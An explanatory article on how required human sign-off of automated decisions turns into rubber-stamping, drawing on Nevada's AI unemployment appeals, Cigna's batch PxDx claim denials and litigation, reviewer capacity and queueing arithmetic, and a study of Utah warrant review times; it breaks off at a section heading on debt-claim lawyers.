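# Human Sign-off on Automated Decisions: How Review Rates and Incentives Turn It into Rubber-stamping

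## What a human sign-off is and why institutions require one

A human sign-off is a person's recorded approval of a machine's output, and the output should not take effect without it. Benefit agencies, insurers and hospitals use software that reads a file and proposes a decision, and an employee then decides whether to approve it. Policy documents usually call that employee the "human in the loop". Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes this arrangement as fast becoming the default safeguard in American rules for AI in government, and warns that policymakers may confuse a person's presence with a person's judgment.

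Sign-off is commonly called rubber-stamping when the reviewer would have approved the output even if it had been wrong. This definition does not depend on whether the reviewer was fast or lazy.

### One claim, from output to appeal

Suppose that Rita Dunne, a warehouse worker, claims unemployment benefit after her employer closes the site. A program at the benefits agency compares her claim form with the employer's report and her pay records. The employer's clerk entered the code for "resigned" by mistake, so the program outputs a recommendation to refuse the claim, with a draft letter. The employer's notice of the closure is attached to her file, but the program does not process attachments.

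The recommendation joins a queue. A reviewer, Tom Pell, opens it and sees the proposed refusal, the reason for it and a link to the file. He can approve the refusal, change it or send it back. If he approves it, the system records his name and the time and posts the letter, and Dunne gets no money that month. If she appeals, someone else will hear her account, but to appeal she must understand the letter, think she has a case and meet the deadline. If she doesn't appeal, the agency may never learn of the mistake.

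Nevada has been preparing a real system of this kind for unemployment appeals. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a state-employed referee still holds the hearing. A Google-run tool then reviews the evidence and the relevant law and produces a ruling, which the referee must sign. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) quotes the journalist Todd Feathers, who explains that a referee who agrees with the ruling signs and issues it, while a referee who disagrees revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The contract required the tool to produce decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. A tool that only just met that standard would give referees one wrong draft in every ten, and their sign-off is meant to keep those errors from reaching claimants.

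**Review time** is the time a reviewer like Pell spends on one case before approving or rejecting it. In Nevada, one official told Route Fifty, in *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), that the referee could spend three to five minutes checking a draft, but an agency spokesperson later told The Nevada Independent that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes. **Reviewer throughput** is the number of cases one reviewer clears in a given period, say 100 a day for Pell. **Batch approval** is signing off on many cases at once. Pell might tick the box at the top of a list and approve forty refusals together, including Dunne's, much as doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly did with medical claims.

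Two other measures are easy to confuse. Suppose the agency rechecks 1,000 of the program's recommendations by hand and finds that 50 were wrong. Pell had changed or rejected 20 of the 1,000, including 15 of the 50 wrong ones.

- His **override rate**, the share of all outputs that he changes or rejects, is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.
- His **detection rate**, the share of wrong outputs that he catches, is 15 out of 50, or 30%.

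The remaining five overrides replaced correct outputs. An agency can calculate the override rate from its logs, but to learn the detection rate, it has to find out which outputs were wrong, which takes much more work.

### What the signature is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that even policymakers who deliberately put a person into an automated process rarely state what they want that person to do. The paper lists nine possible roles, some of which have little to do with the quality of decisions, such as slowing a process down or simply keeping a job. For a claim like Dunne's, five reasons for requiring a signature matter most, and they overlap less than one might expect.

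The most obvious reason to require human sign-off is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked and, when no answer came, began taking their tax refunds and wages, all without an employee's involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations wrong, against 44% where a human had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination. The cases that humans reviewed may have differed from the rest to begin with, so review may not explain the whole gap. The figures suggest that having a reviewer was better than having none but not nearly enough, since 44% of the reviewed accusations were still wrong.

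Reviewers also have the separate job of fitting the rule to the case. Suppose instead that the program proposes to refuse Dunne because she filed two days late, and she did. The output contains no error, but she was in hospital that week, and the agency's rules let staff excuse lateness for good cause. Crootof and colleagues call this kind of adjustment "situational correction" and give a medical example. A program's estimate of a treatment's risk may rest on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion, which is false if the patient is a Jehovah's Witness. When the relevant fact is missing from the file, checking the output against the file won't reveal the problem, so somebody has to know the fact or ask about it.

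Institutions also want someone answerable. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on distributing humanitarian aid, proposes that a system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own, so that the final decision stays with a person whom others can ask for reasons. That works if the person can give them. According to Crootof and colleagues, a reviewer can fairly bear responsibility for the final decision if he has the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Otherwise he may become what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for outcomes he had no real ability to affect.

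Sometimes institutions require a sign-off because the law demands human involvement. Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk, and, as *AllotNet* notes, Article 14 calls for effective human oversight of them. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, also restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so regulators and courts have had to work out when a human's part is only token. A legal duty can make the signature an end in itself. Crootof and colleagues describe a "stand-in" role, in which the human serves as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, and they suspect that many humans in the loop currently play it.

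The last reason is respect for the person affected. Some people hold that letting a machine decide something important about a person reduces her to an object. In the strong version of this view, a human's involvement is itself the remedy. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find perhaps more palatable, the human matters because he takes in her circumstances or gives her a chance to contest the result. Only the weaker version seems plausible for sign-off. Dunne never meets Pell, and she probably doesn't know he exists, so it's hard to see how his click could show her respect unless he had considered her case.

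One signature can serve some of these purposes and fail others. If Pell approves the refusal without reading it, the agency has a name to put against the decision, and an auditor who counts signatures will find none missing. But the error remains, and nobody has considered Dunne's case. If Pell reads everything, finds the closure notice and orders payment, he has caught the error, but Dunne has nobody to question if the agency keeps his name and reasons from her. In the late-filing case, he could check the dates carefully and never learn about the hospital. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a similar division by Eggert, who treats compliance, dignity and responsibility as three separate problems with the idea of "meaningful human control". Asking whether sign-off "works" at an agency is therefore of little use until the agency has said what it wants the signature for.

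*A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), published in The Regulatory Review, summarizes the legal scholar Aziz Huq's argument against a right to a human decision. Huq considers the possible justifications for such a right and finds each inadequate. He would rather give people a right to better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Someone who agrees with him could still want Pell's sign-off if Pell catches enough mistakes. Someone who values answerability or respect for their own sake will probably resist Huq's conclusion, but approval without review offers that person very little too.

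### Sign-off and its neighbours

Institutions use the phrase "human oversight" for several arrangements that would treat Dunne's claim quite differently.

| Arrangement | When a person looks at Dunne's claim | If that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on each case | Before the refusal takes effect | The refusal does not go out |
| Full automation | Never | There is no such person, and the refusal goes out |
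| Checking a sample | Only if her claim falls into the sample, often after the letter has gone | The refusal stands |
| Monitoring with power to stop | Possibly, while the program runs | The refusal goes out |
| Deciding appeals | After the refusal, if she appeals | The refusal normally stands |

The right-hand column follows *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which classifies human involvement by its causal role. It calls a mandatory approval a "gate" because the process can't produce an effective decision without it, and a power to intervene a "switch" because the process runs by default and the person can only redirect it. A small design change can turn one into the other. If the letter goes out automatically unless Pell objects within 24 hours, he is no longer signing off, even though he looks at the same screen and may do the same work.

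A reviewer can still stop Dunne's refusal after a delay if the agency holds the week's decisions until he has gone through them. If the agency releases them first and checks some afterwards, his findings will mostly help later claimants, unless it also reopens her case.

Sampling and monitoring also serve a different purpose from sign-off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting the report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for a decline in the system's performance over many cases. Someone responsible for systemic oversight at Dunne's agency could notice that refusals for "resigned" had doubled since the spring, but Pell, who sees one file at a time, probably couldn't.

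An appeal happens only if the person affected asks for one, whereas sign-off should protect Dunne even if she never complains. *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, published by Tech Policy Press, points to the European right to obtain human intervention in an automated decision, which someone has to invoke after the machine has decided. The Nevada scheme combines appeal and sign-off, since the referee hears the appeal and then signs a ruling that the tool has drafted. If the referee rubber-stamps the draft, the claimant loses the independent review that an appeal is supposed to provide.

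### Speed, and a better test

A quick review can still be a real one, so the review times recorded in the logs are not enough to define rubber-stamping. Suppose the program proposes to refuse Dunne's claim because it arrived on 14 March and the deadline was 12 March, and the screen shows the deadline next to the agency's scan of her date-stamped form. Pell can compare the two dates in a few seconds, and he would notice if the program had misread the stamp. That is a real review of the date, though it doesn't address the question of the hospital.

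A slow approval can still be meaningless. Pell might keep the file open for twenty minutes and read the program's summary three times without ever opening the closure notice. He might also have no power to act on what he finds. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) describes officials who can't depart from the script and so are an ornamental part of the system's interface. A clerk in that position could listen to Dunne for an hour to no effect. The paper also notes that designers sometimes build delay into software to give an appearance of deliberation, because users may distrust an instant result. Nobody can check a document in less time than it takes to open it, so the time spent on a file limits how much checking the reviewer could have done, but it doesn't show how much he did.

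A better test is whether the reviewer would have acted differently had the output been wrong. Baum and Laux point out that people who monitor a system and rightly leave it alone don't change a correct output, but would have stopped a defective one. The same holds for someone who signs. Pell's letter would not go out without his signature, whether he studies every page or approves it without reading it. The test is instead whether his signature depends on the output being right. Baum and Laux accordingly deny that having to click "approve" on every decision makes someone an overseer if they do so without genuine judgment.

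The design of the system can limit what even a careful reviewer achieves. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) define a "real query" as a point where the human's answer can change which outputs are possible. The power to halt doesn't count on its own. If Pell's screen offered only "approve" and "stop", they would call his role "trivial monitoring", though they grant that stopping can be a crucial safety function. If he can turn a refusal into a payment, his role becomes an "endpoint action". The counterfactual test is more lenient, because Pell passes it with either screen if he reliably stops wrong refusals. But Dunne may wait much longer for her money if he can only stop a refusal and not reverse it.

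A reviewer can fail the test without being a bad person. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on his own judgment, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Pell could fall short on any of them, and Dunne would get the same letter. Perhaps nobody told Pell that the program skips attachments. Perhaps he has doubts about the refusal but talks himself out of them, or he can't change it on his screen, or he mainly wants an empty queue by five o'clock.

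A reviewer can also check for one kind of error while rubber-stamping another. For example, a reviewer who always compares the dates but never opens the attachments is checking for lateness and rubber-stamping the reason for leaving work. A single approval won't show which checks were made, because careful and careless reviewers leave the same signature when the output is right.

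## Cigna's bulk claim denials at 1.2 seconds each

The health insurer Cigna refused payment on hundreds of thousands of medical claims by having its doctors approve the denials in batches. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described the practice using internal company documents and interviews with former employees, several of them anonymous. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before a health insurer may refuse it on medical grounds, so the doctor's signature had legal weight. Cigna rejects much of ProPublica's account, and two class actions over the practice are still in progress.

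### From the bill to the refusal letter

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It uses a list of about 50 inexpensive tests and treatments, each with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary. A vitamin D blood test has more than 200 such diagnoses, according to a Cigna Healthcare fact sheet. A doctor who bills for the test enters one code for the test and another for the patient's diagnosis. Software looks up the pair, and if the diagnosis is listed for that test, Cigna pays automatically.

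If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors got these claims in batches and signed the refusals electronically without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said the medical directors would "click and submit", and that fifty refusals took ten seconds. The patient received a letter with a medical director's signature. The treating doctor could then resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code, or the patient could appeal.

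Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, got one of these letters. His doctor suspected that a vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain, and a blood test in the autumn of 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay $350 for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although one could hardly have been documented without a test. He then took the case to an outside reviewer. Seven months after the test, the reviewer found that it had been justified, and Cigna paid.

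### 300,000 denials in about 100 hours

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to documents ProPublica obtained. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in January and February of that year. Two of her colleagues denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000. The total appears to cover the same two months, in which case these three doctors signed most of the denials.

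The individual counts come from a spreadsheet that lists medical directors by name, with a number for each under the heading "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors said these numbers were denials, and Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them. Medical directors received a scorecard like this every month, so Cigna was measuring how fast they cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica mentions no similar scorecard for how many mistakes they caught.

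At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, so one doctor could review them all in two and a half working weeks. At that average pace, the busiest medical director would have needed about 40 hours for her 121,000 refusals, or one working week in a period of more than eight.

If a doctor had instead spent ten minutes on each claim, enough to open the file and read the notes explaining why the patient had the test, the same 300,000 claims would have taken 50,000 hours. A full-time doctor works about 340 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed about 150 doctors reviewing claims full time. These figures support what Alan Muney, the former Cigna chief medical officer whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica: reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

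Doctors could approve fifty denials together, so the average of 1.2 seconds per claim probably doesn't measure how long anyone looked at a single claim. The former Cigna doctor estimated that a batch of fifty took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds per claim. Both times are too short to open a patient's file.

A more serious gap is that neither ProPublica nor Cigna has reported how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong, how often the medical directors overrode the system, or what share of its errors they caught. But if the medical directors saw no patient records, as the former employees say, they can't have caught any error that only the records would reveal.

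Cigna largely left it to patients to catch such errors, and it expected few of them to try. In one document, it estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave 285,000 out of 300,000 denials unchallenged. The patients suing Cigna cite an appeal rate of about 0.2% in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), but that figure comes from an analysis of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, so Cigna's own estimate is the better guide to PxDx. A low appeal rate doesn't show that the denials were right. Some patients may have agreed with Cigna, but former employees told ProPublica that others would rather pay a few hundred dollars than appeal.

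### What it would have cost to read the files

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. The test takes about an hour and costs a few hundred dollars, and Cigna was paying every claim for it without review. Cigna officials estimated that with the change the company would refuse more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs. Their presentation acknowledged that the refusals would "create a negative customer experience" and might increase patients' out-of-pocket costs, but Cigna added the test.

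The expected saving was about $135 per refusal. Former executives said an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse screens the claim before a medical director reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. The table uses $200 as the cost of a review, whether Cigna does it before refusing a claim or on appeal, and Cigna's estimate that 5% of refusals would be appealed.

| What Cigna does with the 17,800 claims | Medical costs saved | Cost of reviews | Net result |
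|---|---|---|---|
| Pays them all | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Refuses them after ordinary review | $2.4 million | $3.56 million | Loses $1.16 million |
| Refuses them in bulk and reviews only the appeals | $2.4 million | $0.18 million | Gains $2.22 million |

The bottom row assumes that every appeal fails. If every appeal succeeded, Cigna would pay back only about $120,000. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx, described the reasoning from an insurer's point of view: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

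So ordinary individual review would have made these denials unprofitable. Muney similarly said that insurers don't want to spend more on reviewing a claim than they would on paying it. If Cigna had been unable to refuse the nerve test without ordinary review, it would probably have kept paying for it. The review requirement would then have benefited patients even though no doctor ever opened their files.

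But Cigna may still have been able to afford some real review. If a medical director's time costs $150 an hour (an assumption, and perhaps a low one), ten minutes costs $25, which leaves $110 of the saving on each refusal. The true margin would be smaller, because somebody has to get the records from the treating doctor, and Cigna would save nothing on claims the medical director decided to pay. Still, a review could have taken much longer than 1.2 seconds without costing a few hundred dollars.

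### Cigna's defence

Cigna Healthcare (2023) defended PxDx in a press release four months after ProPublica's article. The company stressed that PxDx applies only after the patient has had the test or treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. The process is for services such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D screening, which Cigna covers only for particular diagnoses under its published policies. A doctor who entered the wrong code can resubmit the claim with the right one, and Cigna then pays automatically. If the doctor is in Cigna's network, the patient shouldn't get a bill.

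Cigna's figures also make the denials look less alarming. According to its fact sheet, Cigna automatically pays 94% of PxDx claims, and the denials make up less than 1% of its total claims. These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If the 300,000 denials made up the other 6%, about 5 million claims went through PxDx in those two months, and Cigna paid about 4.7 million of them without making doctors wait for a manual check.

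Cigna's lawyers have called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. They point out that Muney himself described PxDx as a way to cheaply identify claims that Cigna "had a right to deny". If every denied claim fell outside the patient's coverage, the quick sign-off did not deprive patients of anything they were entitled to.

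The point about timing is a good answer to the claim that PxDx stopped patients from getting treatment, but a weaker answer to concerns about money. Van Terheyden received a bill, and Cigna's own officials expected some patients to pay more for the nerve test. Howrigon also doubts that the purpose was to speed up payment, since Cigna had been "paying all these claims before". ProPublica's documents support him, at least on the nerve test.

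Accounts of what the medical directors did also conflict. According to the fact sheet, they "review the claims where codes don't match" and can discuss a denial with the treating doctor. Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx denials. Both statements could be true only if signing a batch counts as reviewing the claims in it.

Cigna also objects to the word "algorithm" and describes PxDx as simple sorting technology. It is right that looking up a pair of codes in a list involves no artificial intelligence, though most programmers would probably still call the lookup an algorithm. Whatever it is called, a simple list can also be wrong about a patient. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) repeats its objection to the word but admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The code check was therefore part of the medical decision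 rather than a clerical step before it.

Cigna says it based PxDx largely on processes at Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programs. ProPublica reports that the public system automatically blocks payment for wrongly coded claims but doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds. Even if Cigna's description is more accurate, the comparison supports refusing some claims automatically but doesn't explain why a doctor should sign the refusals.

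Cigna says the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Muney is certain that PxDx improved the company's own profits and "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars". The plaintiffs allege that Cigna itself funded most of their plans, which Cigna denies. If it did fund them, it would gain directly from paying less.

### Did the doctors need to read each file?

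A defender of PxDx could argue that the medical judgment was made earlier, when Cigna wrote its coverage policy and people with medical knowledge presumably considered which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test. If they got the list right, a doctor who opened van Terheyden's file would have reached the same refusal, only more slowly. A fixed list also treats patients with the same codes alike, and 150 doctors working from individual files might not.

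This argument works only if the two codes contain everything that matters. The codes might not match because the patient didn't need the test, the doctor's office chose the wrong code, or the patient needed the test for a reason that isn't on the list. A medical director who sees only the mismatch can't tell which is true. Former Cigna doctors complained that the claims routed for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. Resubmitting the claim fixes a wrong code, if the doctor's office takes the trouble, but it doesn't help a patient whose reason isn't on the list.

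Van Terheyden may have been such a patient. The outside reviewer read his medical record and concluded that he risked bone fractures without supplements. But the second Cigna doctor also referred to his records and still refused the claim, so opening the file didn't guarantee a better decision. The outside reviewer also knew that the test had found a deficiency, which van Terheyden's doctor had only suspected when he ordered it. A single case can't show how often reading the file would have changed the result.

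Even if the list was sound, the argument doesn't justify the signatures. If approving the list is enough, a doctor who signs 121,000 refusals adds nothing, and Cigna could have told patients that their codes didn't match its list. Instead, Van Terheyden received a letter with a doctor's name on it, which he took for a clinical decision by someone who knew nothing about him. Approving rules instead of individual cases may be reasonable for repetitive decisions about inexpensive claims, but the insurer would have to be open about it and the law would have to allow it.

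The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law, which expects them to be objective and flexible in each case. The agency was responding to a reporter's description and had not investigated. Some Cigna executives had also had doubts about whether PxDx was legal. One who helped create it said that they thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone", and that Cigna's legal department approved it.

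### The ruling in Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and five other patients brought the 2024 complaint under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and California's unfair competition law. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on that request on 31 March 2025 in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

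The central issue was a phrase in the plaintiffs' insurance policies. They allege that Cigna promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director" but let PxDx decide instead. Cigna replied that the plaintiffs had refuted their own argument by also alleging that its doctors use PxDx to deny claims in batches. If doctors deny the claims, Cigna argued, then a medical director has made each decision.

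Drozd disagreed. Courts often defer to a plan administrator's reading of its own plan, and he assumed for the sake of argument that Cigna deserved the most deferential standard. He held that even under that standard, Cigna couldn't read the phrase as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because that reading conflicted with the plan's plain language and was an abuse of discretion.

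He applied the same reasoning to a California statute that lets only a licensed physician or other competent health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. The plaintiffs alleged that PxDx was making the refusals. He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request "allegedly cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".

At this stage, a judge generally accepts the plaintiffs' factual claims as true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law, without deciding the merits, as Courthouse News noted in its report on the ruling. The plaintiffs took the 1.2-second figure from ProPublica's article, and Cigna has since denied that allegation in its answer. Drozd did decide how to read the words "by a Medical Director", but the plaintiffs still have to prove that Cigna's doctors worked as they describe.

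Drozd considered evidence on one factual dispute and ruled for Cigna. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces separate letters to the patient and the doctor, and that there were no such letters for Kisting-Leung, Cristina Thornhill or Amanda Bredlow. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence. Drozd found no genuine dispute that these three patients' claims had never gone through PxDx, so Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, couldn't sue over it. Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna had complained from the start that the lawsuit seemed to assume every claim goes through PxDx.

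| Legal claim | Drozd dismissed it for | Drozd let it proceed for |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of the refused benefits (ERISA) | All six plaintiffs | Nobody |
| Breach of fiduciary duty (ERISA) | Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow | Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch, Abdulhussein Abbas |
| Unfair competition (California) | Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow, Rentsch | The other plaintiffs |

The claim for benefits failed because none of the plaintiffs had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Rentsch had also filed that claim and the California one too late. Drozd allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, but the ruling didn't establish that Cigna had refused any bill it should have paid. The objection to how Cigna made its decisions survived, and a patient could win on it even if a careful doctor would also have refused her insurance claim.

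### The lawsuits since the ruling

Cigna answered the complaint in May 2025, raising 41 defences. It admits using PxDx on some of Rentsch's drug tests in 2016 and on some services that Abbas received in 2023, and then refusing to pay for some of them. It maintains that it followed the plans' terms.

By August 2026, only Dababneh and Rentsch remained as named plaintiffs. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which lawyers for both sides filed on 24 August. The filing also describes Snyder v. The Cigna Group, another class action about PxDx, in federal court in Connecticut. Plaintiffs in the two cases were sharing much of the evidence, and Cigna's witnesses were testifying only once for both. Cigna's last corporate representative was due to be deposed on 13–15 October 2026.

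Under the proposed schedule, which needed the judge's approval, the California plaintiffs would file their brief for class certification on 29 October 2026, asking to represent other Cigna members as well as themselves. Cigna would respond in January 2027 and the plaintiffs would reply in March. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

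## How volume fixes the time per decision

Suppose the program at Rita Dunne's agency makes recommendations on 500 claims a day, and Tom Pell and one colleague must sign off on all of them before they go home. Each works seven hours, so together they have 14 hours, or 50,400 seconds. That allows them an average of about 101 seconds per claim at most. If the agency starts getting 1,000 claims a day and hires nobody, the limit falls to about 50 seconds.

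The same reasoning works for any office. The total time spent on reviews equals the number of cases multiplied by the average time per case, and it can't exceed the hours that the reviewers work. Dividing by the number of cases gives the capacity formula:

average review time ≤ (reviewers × working hours) ÷ cases

Pell can give a difficult claim more than 101 seconds, but the time has to come from other claims. If he and his colleague spend ten minutes on each of 20 hard cases, the other 480 get 80 seconds each. The time actually available per claim is even lower, because reviewers also take breaks, answer emails and wait for files to load.

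Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from the time a review needs instead of the time available. If a proper review of a claim takes five minutes, 500 claims a day need almost 42 hours of work, and the agency has only 14 hours. It can review a third of the claims properly, or give every claim a third of the time it needs. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is sound, but few institutions know how long a proper review takes, so they can't easily tell when they have run out of capacity.

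### Why queues grow before the staff run out

The formula assumes that Pell always has another case to open when he finishes one. In practice, claims come in bursts and some take longer than others. Pell can't save idle minutes from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon, so an office with just enough staff on average will still build up a backlog.

The table uses a standard model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Two reviewers share one queue, cases arrive at random, and reviews vary in length but average 100 seconds, so the pair could clear at most 504 cases a day.

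| Cases a day | Share of time the reviewers are busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% | 1 minute |
| 400 | 79% | 3 minutes |
| 450 | 89% | 7 minutes |
| 480 | 95% | 16 minutes |
| 500 | 99% | 1 hour 44 minutes |

In this model, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by u² ÷ (1 − u²), where u is the share of time the reviewers are busy. As u approaches 1, 1 − u² approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The waits are long-run averages in working hours. A real agency's waits would differ, but they would still rise steeply as its reviewers came close to being busy all the time.

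The delay comes from a lack of spare capacity. Suppose 20 extra claims arrive on a Monday morning. At 400 cases a day, the reviewers have room for another 104, so they clear the extra claims in under an hour and a half. At 500 cases a day, they have room for only four more, so clearing the same 20 claims takes five working days. An agency that wants prompt reviews of a fixed length therefore has to pay for some idle time, which a manager could easily mistake for waste.

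### What gives under a deadline

If there is no deadline, the extra cases can stay in the queue and claimants wait longer. A deadline forces the agency to change one of the three quantities in the formula: staff, cases or review time.

The agency could hire more reviewers. To spend 101 seconds on each of 1,000 claims a day, it needs four instead of two. It could also send reviewers fewer cases, for example by letting the program pay uncontested claims without sign-off. Naito describes a less selective approach in scientific publishing, where the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month in 2026.

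Hiring more reviewers requires a budget, and turning cases away usually requires a rule change, but the time spent on each review can shrink without anyone deciding that it should. When Pell sees 60 claims left at four o'clock, he speeds up. His logs still record a human review of every refusal, as his agency's policy requires.

Hiring may also fail to keep up for long. Naito proves that a workload growing by a fixed percentage each year must eventually overtake capacity that grows by a fixed amount, however large the initial margin. If the workload grows by 30% a year and the staff stays constant, doubling the staff at the start delays this by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps much more. Few workloads grow at a constant rate forever, though, and Naito limits the argument to fields such as patents, court filings and peer review, where anyone may submit and AI makes submitting easy.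 In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. A hospital's own doctors reviewing AI-assisted diagnoses don't face such a surge, because the hospital controls its caseload.

The formula gives only the maximum time per decision, and reviewers can work far faster than their workload requires, as Cigna's busiest medical director apparently did. A short review time is therefore weak evidence that reviewers were overwhelmed, unless we also know how many cases they had.

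### Search warrants in Utah

American police generally need a judge's approval to search a home, and the judge should give it only if there is probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing the search will turn up evidence of a crime. In Utah, an officer applies online by choosing a template, filling in the facts and submitting the result as a sworn affidavit. The system alerts the judge on call and records the time from when the judge opens the affidavit to when the judge refuses the application or sends back a signed warrant.

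De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants*, used those timestamps to study 33,465 applications that about 120 judges handled between March 2017 and January 2020. The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and judges finished more than one in ten within a minute. They approved over 93% of applications on first submission and over 98% eventually. The review times are upper limits on the attention each affidavit got, since the clock also ran while the judge edited the warrant or did something else.

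Judges who saw early results objected that many warrants need little thought. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested several versions of this objection:

- Warrants for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers are short and repetitive. Without them, the median approval time rose from 2:50 to 3:11.
- A judge who has already refused an application may need to check only the correction. On first submissions alone, the median approval took 2:53.
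- Officers often file nearly identical affidavits in one investigation. After the researchers removed affidavits that closely resembled others, the median fell slightly, to about 2:39.

The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. Only about 465 of those words described the facts, so a judge who skipped the boilerplate and the officer's account of his own qualifications could read the rest in two minutes, and three minutes might be enough for a typical case. But if judges were reading only the facts, they should have taken longer when there were more facts to read, and the correlation between review time and the length of the factual part was only 0.066, close to zero. After controlling for the judge, the district and the type of warrant, de Figueiredo and colleagues did find that each additional 600 words in the whole affidavit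 was associated with about another minute of review. They conclude that judges skimmed at least half of the approved affidavits or didn't read them in full.

Refusals took a median of 6:54, more than twice as long as approvals, even though a judge can refuse as soon as one legal requirement is missing but has to check all of them before approving. The pattern suggests that judges expect to approve and slow down when something looks wrong. Judges did send some applications back, so the review wasn't pure rubber-stamping. But the researchers also read a random sample of approved affidavits and found some that were unconstitutionally vague, relied on uncorroborated evidence or contained important errors that the judge had missed. They couldn't calculate a detection rate because they had neither a standard for how long a review should take nor the text of the refused applications.

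Search warrants alone left Utah's judges time for longer reviews. Officers filed about 37 applications a day in 2019, and each of the state's eight judicial districts typically had one judge on call. The busiest district averaged about 15 applications a day over the whole period, which would take about 45 minutes at three minutes each and two and a half hours at ten. But the judge on call also handled arrest warrants, protective orders, first appearances and bail decisions, often late at night. The warrant data don't include that work, so they can't show whether total volume forced judges to work this fast.

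Among judges in the busiest district, the slowest typically took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. The mix of cases may differ somewhat between shifts, but a difference that large suggests that habit matters as well as workload. Quick reviews also predate electronic filing. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings in person and recorded a median of 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

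Local journalism first drew attention to how quickly Utah judges review warrants. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) described a judge who spent 26 seconds on a nine-page affidavit before allowing a search of a massage parlour. Court officials replied that he might have read an earlier version or seen the same facts in a related application. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that some groups wanted a law requiring judges to explain in writing why they had signed. The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the Harvard Law Review study contained inaccuracies and methodological problems. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) reports that a law-school panel discussed the study in February 2026.

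### Lawyers who sign debt claims in seconds

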